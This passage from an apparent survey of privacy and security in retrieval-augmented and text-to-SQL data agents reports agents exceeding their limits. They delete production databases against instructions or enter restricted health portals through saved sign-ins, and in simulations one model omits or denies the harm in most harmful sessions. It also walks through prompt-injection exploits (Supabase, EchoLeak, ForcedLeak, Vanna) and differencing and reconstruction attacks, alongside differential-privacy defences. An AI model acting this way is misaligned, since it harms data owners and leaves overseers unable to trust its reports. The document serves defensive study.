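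Bodea and colleagues also found very few tests on live systems and no experiments that combined defences at different stages. A company that redacts its documents, filters the search results and checks the answers therefore has little evidence on whether these measures work together. Redaction might remove the words the search needs to find the right passage. The literature search ended in July 2025, so the review doesn't cover later defences such as CanaryRAG.

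### The missing benchmark

Lahjouji and Colaco's June 2026 survey compared 13 benchmarks and attack tests, each of which focuses on one part of the system. For example, SecureSQL tests databases, the extraction attacks of Qi, Zhang and colleagues test document stores, AgentDojo tests planted instructions in tools, and MEXTRA tests memory. None of the 13 tests an agent across a database, a document store, tools and memory under a single stated privacy policy.

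An agent could pass all these tests and still leak information as it moves from one part of the system to another. Suppose the support company's policy allows staff to use a customer's reasons for late payment only to arrange new terms. For that purpose, an agent reads a ticket about a hospital stay and saves a summary in its memory. A week later, it retrieves the summary while preparing a sales call and copies it into the briefing. The database query and the use of memory were both permitted, so someone can detect the breach only by tracing the information from the ticket to the briefing and knowing the purpose for which the company may use it.

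A benchmark for such cases would have to record queries, retrieved passages, tool calls and saved notes, because checking the briefing alone wouldn't show where the information came from. It would also have to measure whether the agent completed its work, because an agent can avoid leaks by returning nothing.

The two benchmarks published after the survey fill only part of the gap. Fei and Yang use explicit permissions and realistic databases, but their test ends after one query. PrivacyBench follows an agent through several tasks and sources of personal data, with a stated list of recipients for each secret, but it contains no database or company document store. It also examines only actions that change something or send information to others. An agent that fetched a thousand unnecessary customer records and mentioned none of them would pass, although the model's supplier would have received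 them all.

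## Reports from deployed systems

A vulnerability report describes a way to attack a real product, usually with a demonstration. Many of these flaws receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets vendors and customers refer to the same flaw. The report shows that the attack was possible in a product people were using, which an experiment on a home-made system can't do. But a demonstration needs only one success, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether anyone has used it on a victim.

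Very few of these flaws are known to have harmed anyone. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public reports about AI agents from 2022 to September 2026, and counted harm as real only if somebody outside the demonstration suffered it. Two of the 199 flaws that researchers had disclosed responsibly had documented harm of this kind.

### A support ticket that reached the whole database

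Many agents reach a database through a connector, a small program that offers them tools such as "run this query". Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such tools.

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack through the connector of Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases. The test project was a customer support system much like the example company's, with an additional table of secret access tokens:

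1. The attacker opened a support ticket containing instructions for a coding assistant.
2. A developer asked the assistant, which used the Supabase connector, to show the latest tickets.
3. The assistant read the ticket, queried the token table and wrote the tokens into the ticket's thread.
4. The attacker reloaded the ticket and read them.

The attacker controlled only the text of the ticket. Database rules blocked support staff from reading the tokens, but the assistant connected with an administrative key that bypasses such rules. Because the assistant also had permission to write, it could leak the tokens through the ticket thread without email or web access. Supabase responded by recommending a read-only mode and by wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands in them. The demonstration used invented data, and General Analysis reported no real victim.

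### A read-only connector that could write

Read-only mode closes that return path only if it works. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a packaged Postgres connector that was advertised as read-only but could be made to write. It opened a read-only transaction and then passed on whatever SQL the model had written, so if the SQL contained several statements, one could end the transaction and the rest would run without the restriction. The flaw had been public for more than a year, and users had downloaded the package over 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. Park's team reported it to Docker in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the library soon afterwards.

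This flaw mattered less before agents, because few people who could send queries to the connector had a reason to attack it. An agent that reads support tickets lets strangers reach the connector. A database login without write permission would have blocked the writes despite the flaw.

Park shows no real attack through the connector. The download count doesn't show how many companies used the connector with live data, since one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times. Park also argues that role-based access control restricts tables but not rows. Postgres does offer row-level rules, and the Supabase test project used them, but the administrative key bypassed them.

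### EchoLeak and a web form at Salesforce

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft and published it in June 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee one email. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for planted commands missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search retrieved the email together with private documents. Following the instructions, the model put the most sensitive details into the address of an image, which the employee's browser then loaded. The researchers got around Microsoft's list of permitted addresses by routing the request through one of Microsoft's services.

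EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on anything, but it did depend on a question that retrieved the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstration, although the title of a well-known paper on it calls it a real-world exploit.

In September 2025 Noma Security published a similar attack, ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. The attacker hid instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and put customer details into an image URL. Salesforce's list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired, so the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce took the domain back and began to enforce the list more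 strictly. Noma reported no theft by anyone else.

Willison lists 17 cases of data theft demonstrated on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, including Slack, Amazon Q and GitLab. The list doesn't show how much harm these flaws caused.

### Vanna and the chart

Vanna, an open-source text-to-SQL library, had a flaw (CVE-2024-5565) unrelated to database permissions. After running a query, Vanna by default asked the model to write Python code to chart the results, then ran the code on the application's server. The security firm JFrog showed in 2024 that a user could phrase a question so that this code did something other than draw a chart. An attacker with access only to the question box could therefore take control of the server and obtain any passwords stored there.

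A read-only database login doesn't help here because the harmful code doesn't have to go through the database. Vanna's maintainers published advice on running the generated code in an isolated environment. JFrog demonstrated the attack in its report but did not identify any victims.

### Databases lost without an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of incidents with language-model agents from January 2025 to October 2026. They checked each report against the most detailed source available, such as a company's investigation. They corrected 76 records and found that two contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's investigators attributed the deletion to people.

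The team then kept 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own action had caused the harm. Of these, 72 did real damage, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Only two were prompt injections. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and ten incidents disclosed data.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent's development work used the same database as the live site, so a routine operation during development destroyed live records.

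Alexey Grigorev described losing the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site for people who work with data. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a command that removes all the infrastructure described in a file, and that file described the live site.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, write that it was meant to work in a test environment, ran into a problem with its credentials and sent a deletion command to the hosting company. Recovery relied partly on a three-month-old backup. Halamish and Tokarev write that recovery took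 more than two days, while the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives an outage of 30 hours.

IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) quotes the security adviser George Gerchow, who blames two design choices: the agent's credentials authorised the deletion, and the same interface controlled the backups. Restricting the database login would not have prevented the deletion, because the command went to the company that hosted the database. Separate backups that the same credentials could not reach would have limited the loss.

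These agents wrote software or managed servers, so they had far more power than a text-to-SQL agent needs. The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that only answers questions would damage a database. They are most relevant to companies that let one data agent run queries, code and cloud commands under the same credentials.

Accidents can also expose data. In September 2026 the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In other incidents, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. As with the deletions, nobody had checked whether the agents' access was appropriate for the task.

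### Rebuilding the incidents

An incident happens once, so a report can blame the wrong cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore rebuilt 96 incidents offline in 108 versions. Nearly all had a control with the same task but without the suspected hazard. For a model M, they measured

τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

In the Replit case, the agent had to fix a bug in a demonstration program whose tests used the production database. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database and in none of the 15 controls, which supports the explanation about the shared database.

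Across all the rebuilt incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. In the rebuilt Medicare incident, the models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

The researchers then looked for why the models caused harm, using the cases that each model had repeated most often. After every tool output, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent with the other models. With a note of the same length about something else, it stayed between 83 and 98 per cent. The models had often failed to recognise a danger that a careful engineer would have noticed, although Gemini 3.5 Flash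 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash frequently went ahead even after a warning.

The agent's own report is a poor way to find out about such damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so a company needs the database's logs to know what happened.

The rates come from simulations of incidents that somebody thought worth reporting, so they don't predict how often an agent fails in ordinary work. The product built around the model also affects the outcome. The team ran OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code three times each in the Replit scenario, and both asked for permission and deleted nothing. Neither deleted anything in the scenario based on Grigorev's account, but that scenario lacks the conversation that led up to the command, so the result doesn't contradict the account.

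### Where the figure of 188 comes from

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, report 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records through a series of prompts, and the research team then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including the 188.

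The published breakdown doesn't match either total. It lists 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218. Elsewhere, the article replaces the 22 cases of exposed data with 18 cases of data loss. Some entries also fit the description poorly. The exposure of customer data at Sears Home Services, for example, came from a publicly accessible database or interface, which is an ordinary configuration mistake. Other entries rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. Three supposedly separate incidents each involved a bill of $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same story.

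Halamish and Tokarev also write that an Amazon agent called Kiro decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that its agent was responsible and blames misconfigured access controls. The two explanations partly overlap, since an agent can delete an environment only if the access controls allow it.

Other catalogues arrive at different numbers because they count different things:

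| Source | Period | What it counts | Cases without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | September 2023 to May 2026 | Harm to organisations from AI systems | 188 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to September 2026 | Real harm, including from self-driving vehicles | 87 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to September 2026 | Real harm from the actions of generative AI agents | 34 |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | Real harm from an agent's own decision | 62 |

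Adversa AI, another security vendor, counts only nine documented cases of coding agents destroying data in fourteen months. It estimates that users had switched off the safeguards in about half of them. Halamish and Tokarev list 65 deletions, but over a longer period and with looser criteria.

Cyera has a commercial interest in a high count. Its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) uses the same theme to introduce a product for supervising agents. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent security products. None of these counts can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The rise that Halamish and Tokarev report from December 2025 could come from more dangerous agents, more users or more attention. They argue that companies hide many cases, which is plausible, especially for leaks that cause no visible damage.

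### Planted text on the public web

Researchers can at least search for the text that attackers plant. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google used software to find typical phrases and Gemini to assess whether they were out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the suspicious text was harmless discussion of prompt injection. The real attempts were mainly pranks, requests to keep AI systems away, and text meant to make AI answers promote the site's owner. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google judged them crude and thought most came from people experimenting.

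The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. The search also left out most social media and would have missed attackers who avoid the usual phrases.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of them. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Their targets included search systems, customer support agents and software that screens job applicants.

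The same team tested 13 models on such pages. The models complied in up to 8 per cent of cases, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure reduced compliance. Many RAG systems convert pages to plain text before cutting them into passages, which can make a hidden comment look like any other sentence.

Some attempts were clearly meant to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a three-dollar licence with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained instructions for agents to treat the site as the authoritative source. Both campaigns manipulated search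 results to rank high.

Zscaler tried the pages on 26 models in its test environment, and four made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The report documents real attempts, but the only agents it describes making payments were in Zscaler's tests.

### Tools for sale and confirmed losses

Criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection and advertising them on closed forums, according to findings from the security firm Proofpoint that Tarre (2026) reported in July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection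 is taking hold in the wild* reports that the firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Confirmed losses are much rarer than attempts. In one known case, a trader posted a message in Morse code, xAI's chatbot Grok relayed it as a transfer order, and an agent sent billions of crypto tokens from a verified wallet. The number of tokens does not indicate their value.

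The catalogues disagree on how much harm comes from attackers. Among cases in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, Kumar and colleagues attribute 44 of 81 to attacks in the wild, while Wang, Alam and colleagues find an attacker in ten of 72. Much of the gap probably comes from their inclusion rules. Kumar and colleagues include misuse, such as criminals using agents against other people, while Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. Both find that prompt injection demonstrations far outnumber documented victims. In Wang, Alam and colleagues' catalogue, 76 of the 89 attacks demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections.

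### How the incidents compare with the laboratory results

Published attacks often fail when repeated on newer models. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt twelve prompt injection exploits against commercial products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, and ran each three times on five models. Only two of the 180 sessions ended in harm. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so failed retrieval explains only some of the failed attacks.

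Some of the rebuilt products also lacked a feature that the original attack had used, such as automatic image loading. With such details added, five of eight exploits worked on the older GPT-4.1-mini, and zero to four worked on each of the five newer models. EchoLeak did not work on any model, even after further changes.

Attacks succeeded more often in *Data Agents Under Attack* (17 to 18 per cent on the newer models), perhaps because those tests also included false figures and malicious users. A model trained to spot planted commands may not recognise these. A real attacker would also rewrite an exploit that failed. Park reports that hidden text in a passport image caused an identity-checking agent to leak other customers' records, and that the attack at least partly succeeded against models from nearly every vendor tested. Park doesn't say how many attempts this took.

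Websites that try to manipulate AI recommendations are a close real-world counterpart to poisoning with false content. Zscaler's DeBank test is also consistent with the laboratory finding that correct passages weaken the effect of a false one. However, there seems to be no public account of a forged policy in a company's document store changing a data agent's figures.

Most reported cases of drained resources so far have been accidents rather than attacks. Halamish and Tokarev describe a loop that made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in one weekend. Google found a web page that lures AI systems to an endless stream of text, which may waste their resources, but Google reports no damage.

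The nearest confirmed case of extraction came from ordinary retrieval and required no planted command. Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot returned the cached contents of private code repositories, including working passwords or keys. There is no well-documented case of a criminal using the query methods from the experiments to copy a company's document store.

There also seem to be no public reports of membership inference, inversion of stolen embeddings, schema reconstruction or backdoors in deployed text-to-SQL models. This is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of reports of deleted databases would be. A company notices when its database is gone, but an attacker who asks thirty ordinary-looking questions about a letter leaves only normal entries in the log.

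## Mathematical limits on what answers reveal

Compositional leakage can take no more than a subtraction, as with the support agent's two counts of business customers in Leeds. The same method works on sums of money. Suppose a tax office lets researchers ask a text-to-SQL agent for totals but not for individual tax returns. One region, a small island, has a single taxpayer. A researcher asks for two totals:

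```sql
SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers;
-- 48,230,000

SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers WHERE region <> 'Island';
-- 48,188,400
```

The difference, 41,600, is the islander's tax. Statisticians call this a differencing attack, and some of the data agents that Wang and colleagues tested allowed it.

### Minimum group sizes

A common precaution is to refuse totals for small groups. If the minimum is ten people, the agent rejects a query about the island alone but answers both queries above, because each covers thousands of taxpayers. The office could also refuse any query whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. The researcher can then ask for three totals: the whole country (48,230,000), the northern mainland (29,710,000) and the southern mainland (18,478,400). The agent answers all three, because any two of these groups differ by thousands of people, and subtracting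 both mainland totals from the national one gives 41,600 again.

A complete check would have to consider every combination of past answers, including answers to other users who might share them. It would also have to account for what people already know. Someone who knows what nine members of a ten-person group paid can work out what the tenth paid from one permitted total. Lahjouji and Colaco add that the information someone combines can come from several agents, none of which discloses anything sensitive by itself. As a remedy, they prefer information-flow control, which tracks data from step to step.

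### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Another precaution is to make every answer slightly wrong by adding random errors, known as noise. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors have to be. Their database is a list of n secret bits, which might record whether each of n clients has defaulted on a loan. The attacker chooses groups of clients and asks how many in each group have defaulted. If the errors are much smaller than √n, he can recover almost the whole list:

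1. He asks about random groups, tossing a coin for each client to decide whether to include that client. The number of questions he needs grows only a little faster than n.
2. He uses a computer to find a list of bits that is consistent with all the answers.

Suppose there are 10,000 clients, so √n is 100, and no answer is off by more than 5. Any candidate list consistent with the answers must then give a count within 10 of the true count on every question. If a list is wrong about 1,000 clients, its count for a random group typically differs from the true count by about √1,000/2, or 16, so about half of the questions rule it out. After enough questions, only lists that are almost entirely correct remain.

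The attacker has to be able to specify the groups. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that he does this using facts he already knows about the people in the data, such as their client numbers.

The attack also works in practice. Diffix, a commercial system, added noise to its answers to SQL counting queries and suppressed low counts. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim attacked it in late 2017 and early 2018 under a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes how they limited the suppression's effect by choosing a range of client numbers that contained many clients. The original attack required a complete list of the client numbers, which an outsider may not have, but further experiments showed that the numbers in use could be inferred. This attack and another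 in 2020 exposed several vulnerabilities, which Diffix's makers have since addressed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, whatever the attacker knows or asks. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a procedure that uses randomness to produce an answer. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

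Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if δ is zero, one record can make any output at most 10.5 per cent more likely. An attacker who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a letter is in the data can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent.

The number δ (delta) is the probability that the limit set by ε fails. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.001, that procedure would expose ten records on average.

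A system can meet the definition for a count by adding noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, which is negligible in a count of 40,000 but makes a count of four meaningless. A total needs more noise, because one person can change it by more than one. If the tax office includes at most 100,000 of each person's tax in the total, the average error at ε = 0.1 is one million. That is about 2 per cent of the national total but 24 times the islander's tax.

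### How budgets add up

A researcher could ask for the same total 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the error about tenfold. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the budgets. Under basic composition, k answers, each with a budget of ε, together satisfy differential privacy with a budget of kε, even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. One hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore add up to ε = 10.

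Each answer can multiply the attacker's odds by up to e^0.1, so 100 answers can multiply them by up to e^10, or about 22,000. An attacker who began with an even chance could become 99.995 per cent certain, and one who began with a chance of one in 10,000 could reach 69 per cent. These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less.

The worst case requires every answer to favour the attacker as much as possible, which is unlikely. Advanced composition uses this fact to give a lower total in return for a small additional failure probability δ′:

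ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = one in a million, the total ε is 6.3 instead of 10, so the odds can grow by a factor of about 550 instead of 22,000.

The improvement requires a small budget for each answer. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of differentially private RAG, that this formula doesn't help once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69, because its last term alone is then at least kε. Even the best possible general bound hardly helps at larger budgets. For 100 answers, it gives a total of 83.5 instead of 100 at ε = 1, but 199.6 instead of 200 at ε = 2. RAG systems usually use more than that on a single answer.

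Data agents make the accounting harder because one question from a user may lead to a dozen exploratory queries, each using some of the privacy budget. Lahjouji and Colaco list budgeting over a whole session as an open problem. Giving each user a separate budget doesn't solve it, since users can pool their answers.

### Writing a private answer

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, solved this by letting separate groups of documents vote on each token:

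1. The search fetches the most relevant documents, and the software divides them at random into groups. In the experiments, there were 30 to 50 groups of one document each.
2. The model reads the question with each group separately and proposes a next token for each.
3. The software counts the proposals, adds noise to the counts and selects the winner.
4. It adds the winning token to the answer and repeats the process.

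Suppose an employee of the support company asks how long refunds usually take, and the search fetches 40 tickets. The model proposes "ten" for 31 of them and "five" for six. Removing any one ticket changes one vote, so the answer almost certainly stays the same.

Every vote uses part of the budget, so this method can run out before it answers the question. Asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped. An improved version also has the model propose each token without seeing any documents. If a noisy test shows that about half of the groups or more agree with the proposal, the software uses it and doesn't hold a private vote. The total budget used depends on the number of private votes, not on the length of the answer. Words such as "Gatsby" then use none of the budget, which leaves enough for "novel".

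The table shows the share of 100 trivia questions that OPT 1.3B, a small model from 2022, answered correctly with the best settings for each budget.

| ε for one answer | Private vote on every token | Private vote only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

Across the three main models, the improved version mostly beat a model without retrieval only at ε = 10 or more. The test also favoured the method, because Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents in Wikipedia.

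Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use less of the privacy budget by releasing only keywords. Their system writes one answer from each of 80 documents and counts how many answers contain each word. If there is a clear gap between the most common words and the rest, changing one document can't alter which words are on top. A noisy test checks for this gap. If the test passes, the model writes a final answer from only the question and those words. If it fails, the model answers without retrieval. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, the F1 score for overlap with the correct answer was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. The method saves a useful amount of budget, but the accuracy gains are small and each budget still covers only one answer.

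### Many questions under one budget

At ε = 10 per answer, 100 answers have a combined bound of 1,000, which is practically no guarantee. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. A question draws on the budgets of only those documents whose relevance exceeds a threshold, and a document whose budget is used up is excluded from later searches. The combined bound then depends on how often the system may use each document, not on the number of questions.

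In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one question. With a total ε of 10, OPT 1.3B, Pythia 1.4B and Mistral 7B did better with the method than without retrieval in most tests on two sets of 100 unrelated questions. Answering each question separately needed a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy.

The method works less well when people ask about the same things. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to one question in 100 has an even chance of still being in use after about 70 questions, while for a document relevant to one in four, the figure is fewer than three. If the support company has an outage and ten managers ask about it, those who ask later may get worse answers because the best tickets are no longer in use. A hostile user could probably cause this on purpose. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the store, which uses no more of the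 privacy budget because those answers are already private.

A second version of the method uses a little of the privacy budget to set a separate threshold for each question, so that it wastes fewer documents. On related questions, this raised the share of fetched documents that were among the 50 most relevant from 17.6 to 40.7 per cent.

Koga and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks at ε = 10, and the attacks did no better than chance. These results are encouraging, but the privacy guarantee at ε = 10 doesn't imply them. Zhang, who co-wrote both papers, notes that ε = 10 would permit an attack with an AUC of 0.99995, and that the tests drew members and non-members from different populations. Zhang also found no justification in these papers, based on the needs of a real deployment, for choosing ε = 10, which is roughly where the methods begin to be useful.

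### Synthetic replacement corpora

An operator can also spend the whole budget in advance on an artificial document store and answer every question from that. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, build one as follows:

1. A language model extracts keywords from each document, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts.
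2. The most frequent keywords define clusters, and each document joins a limited number of them. A noisy average of the embeddings helps to remove documents that don't fit.
3. For each cluster, the model rephrases all the documents at once. The software limits each document's influence on every token, adds up the preferences and draws a token at random.
4. The model discards synthetic texts that look useless for the intended task.

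Anything computed only from these texts has the same guarantee, so answering more questions doesn't weaken it. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. The per-answer method, from *RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024), works much like the voting method but combines the model's token probabilities instead of counting votes.

| Task | No retrieval | Synthetic store, ε = 10 in total | Per-answer method, ε = 10 each | Ordinary RAG |
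|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming invented diseases | 0% | 61.3% | 48.9% | 86.2% |
| Recommending films | 43.6% | 54.1% | 56.8% | 70.8% |
| Quiz questions | 88.2% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 95.1% |

The per-answer method had a combined budget of about 10,000 for the 1,000 questions on diseases, so the synthetic store did better with a thousandth of the budget. Mori and colleagues also asked 100 times which patient had a given disease. Ordinary RAG produced 81 full names from the records, and the synthetic store produced one. But they set δ at 0.001, which is high for a store with thousands of records.

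The better result comes from clustering. Two earlier methods of generating private text, which reproduce the general character of a collection, scored 0 per cent on the invented diseases. However, any detail missing from the synthetic texts is unavailable for every later question. New documents also require new synthetic texts, and regenerating them from the same records every day at ε = 10 would use a privacy budget of 300 in a 30-day month under basic composition.

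### Facts held in one record

No method can both protect a single record and reliably return a fact that only this record contains. Let p be the probability that an answer states the fact when the record is in the store, and p₀ the probability when it isn't. The definition requires

p ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

If the model can't guess the fact, p₀ is zero and p can't exceed δ. At δ = 0.0001, at most one answer in 10,000 can contain the fact. This limit follows from the definition, so a better algorithm won't change it. A customer who asks about her own ticket wants this kind of fact, and the company should protect it with access permissions instead.

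By the same formula, ε = 10 rules out little for facts that are easy to guess. A model has about one chance in 365 of guessing a customer's birthday. Multiplying that chance by 22,000 gives a number far above 1, so the guarantee would allow a system to state the birthday correctly every time. At ε = 1, the system could state it correctly in no more than about 0.7 per cent of answers.

The same limit applies to citations. Zhang shows that a private system can't display its original sources. A document that isn't in the store has no chance of being displayed, so displaying it with certainty when it is there would require δ = 1. A company that uses RAG so that staff can check answers against the documents would have to give up that feature or replace the documents with sanitised versions.

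In practice, current methods need many records that agree. Grislain tested about 5,000 invented medical records at ε of about 5, and accuracy became reasonable only when at least 100 documents contained similar information. Mori and colleagues found a similar pattern with Phi-4-mini:

| Documents naming the disease | Per-answer method | Synthetic store |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 30–60 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
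| 60–90 | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 90–120 | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| 120–150 | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| Over 150 | 75.1% | 79.1% |

Mori and colleagues regard the failure on rare diseases as inherent, since a reliable answer would reveal that such patients exist. That is true of a disease found in one record, but differential privacy at ε = 10 allows a much more reliable answer for a disease found in 30, so better methods may improve on these results.

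### Documents and people

All these systems protect individual documents, but one patient or customer may have many. The general bound for a person with m documents is mε, so for a patient with 20 records in a store protected at ε = 10, it weakens to 200. The bound on the failure probability grows even faster. Zhang calculates that with δ = 0.0001 and ε = 10, two documents raise it to 2.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the general bound guarantees nothing here, although an analysis of the particular method might give a tighter bound.

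Grislain suggests merging all the documents about one person into a single document. The company then needs to know which documents belong to whom, and the search has to compare a question with a customer's entire history instead of with one relevant ticket. Some documents also concern more than one person, such as a letter from a patient about her husband's illness.

The experiments don't show how much this matters, because Wikipedia articles have no owners in this sense. Koga et al. and Wu et al. treated each medical dialogue as one document, and neither paper reports how many dialogues came from the same patient.

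### Random projection without a guarantee

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that differential privacy demands more than is necessary to stop known attacks. Their method multiplies the embeddings of all documents and questions by the same secret matrix of random numbers, which shortens each embedding to 100 numbers:

x′ = Rx

Such a projection roughly preserves the distances between embeddings, so the search still finds relevant passages but sometimes returns a near neighbour instead of the best match. The table shows results on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with Koga and colleagues' method run at ε = 10.

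| Model | Measure | Ordinary RAG | Voting method | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Answer quality (F1) | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Leakage | 21.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 1B | Answer quality (F1) | 97.2 | 42.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 1B | Leakage | 37.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Random projection was also about as fast as ordinary RAG, at nine seconds per answer, while the voting method took more than four minutes.

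Yao and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and their tests considerably limit the attacker, who sees only the answers and doesn't know the matrix. The system blocks any query repeated more than ten times, and the attacks that adapt to earlier answers stop after 200 queries. The protection is also hard to explain, because the passage the search selects still enters the prompt unchanged. A near neighbour that replaces the best match may contain another person's phone number.

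In one of the paper's own examples, protecting privacy harms integrity. Asked which of two film directors was born first, the protected system named the right one but gave false birth dates for both. Yao and colleagues count this as successful protection because the real dates stayed secret, but an employee who relied on the false dates would have been misinformed.

### Encrypted and isolated retrieval

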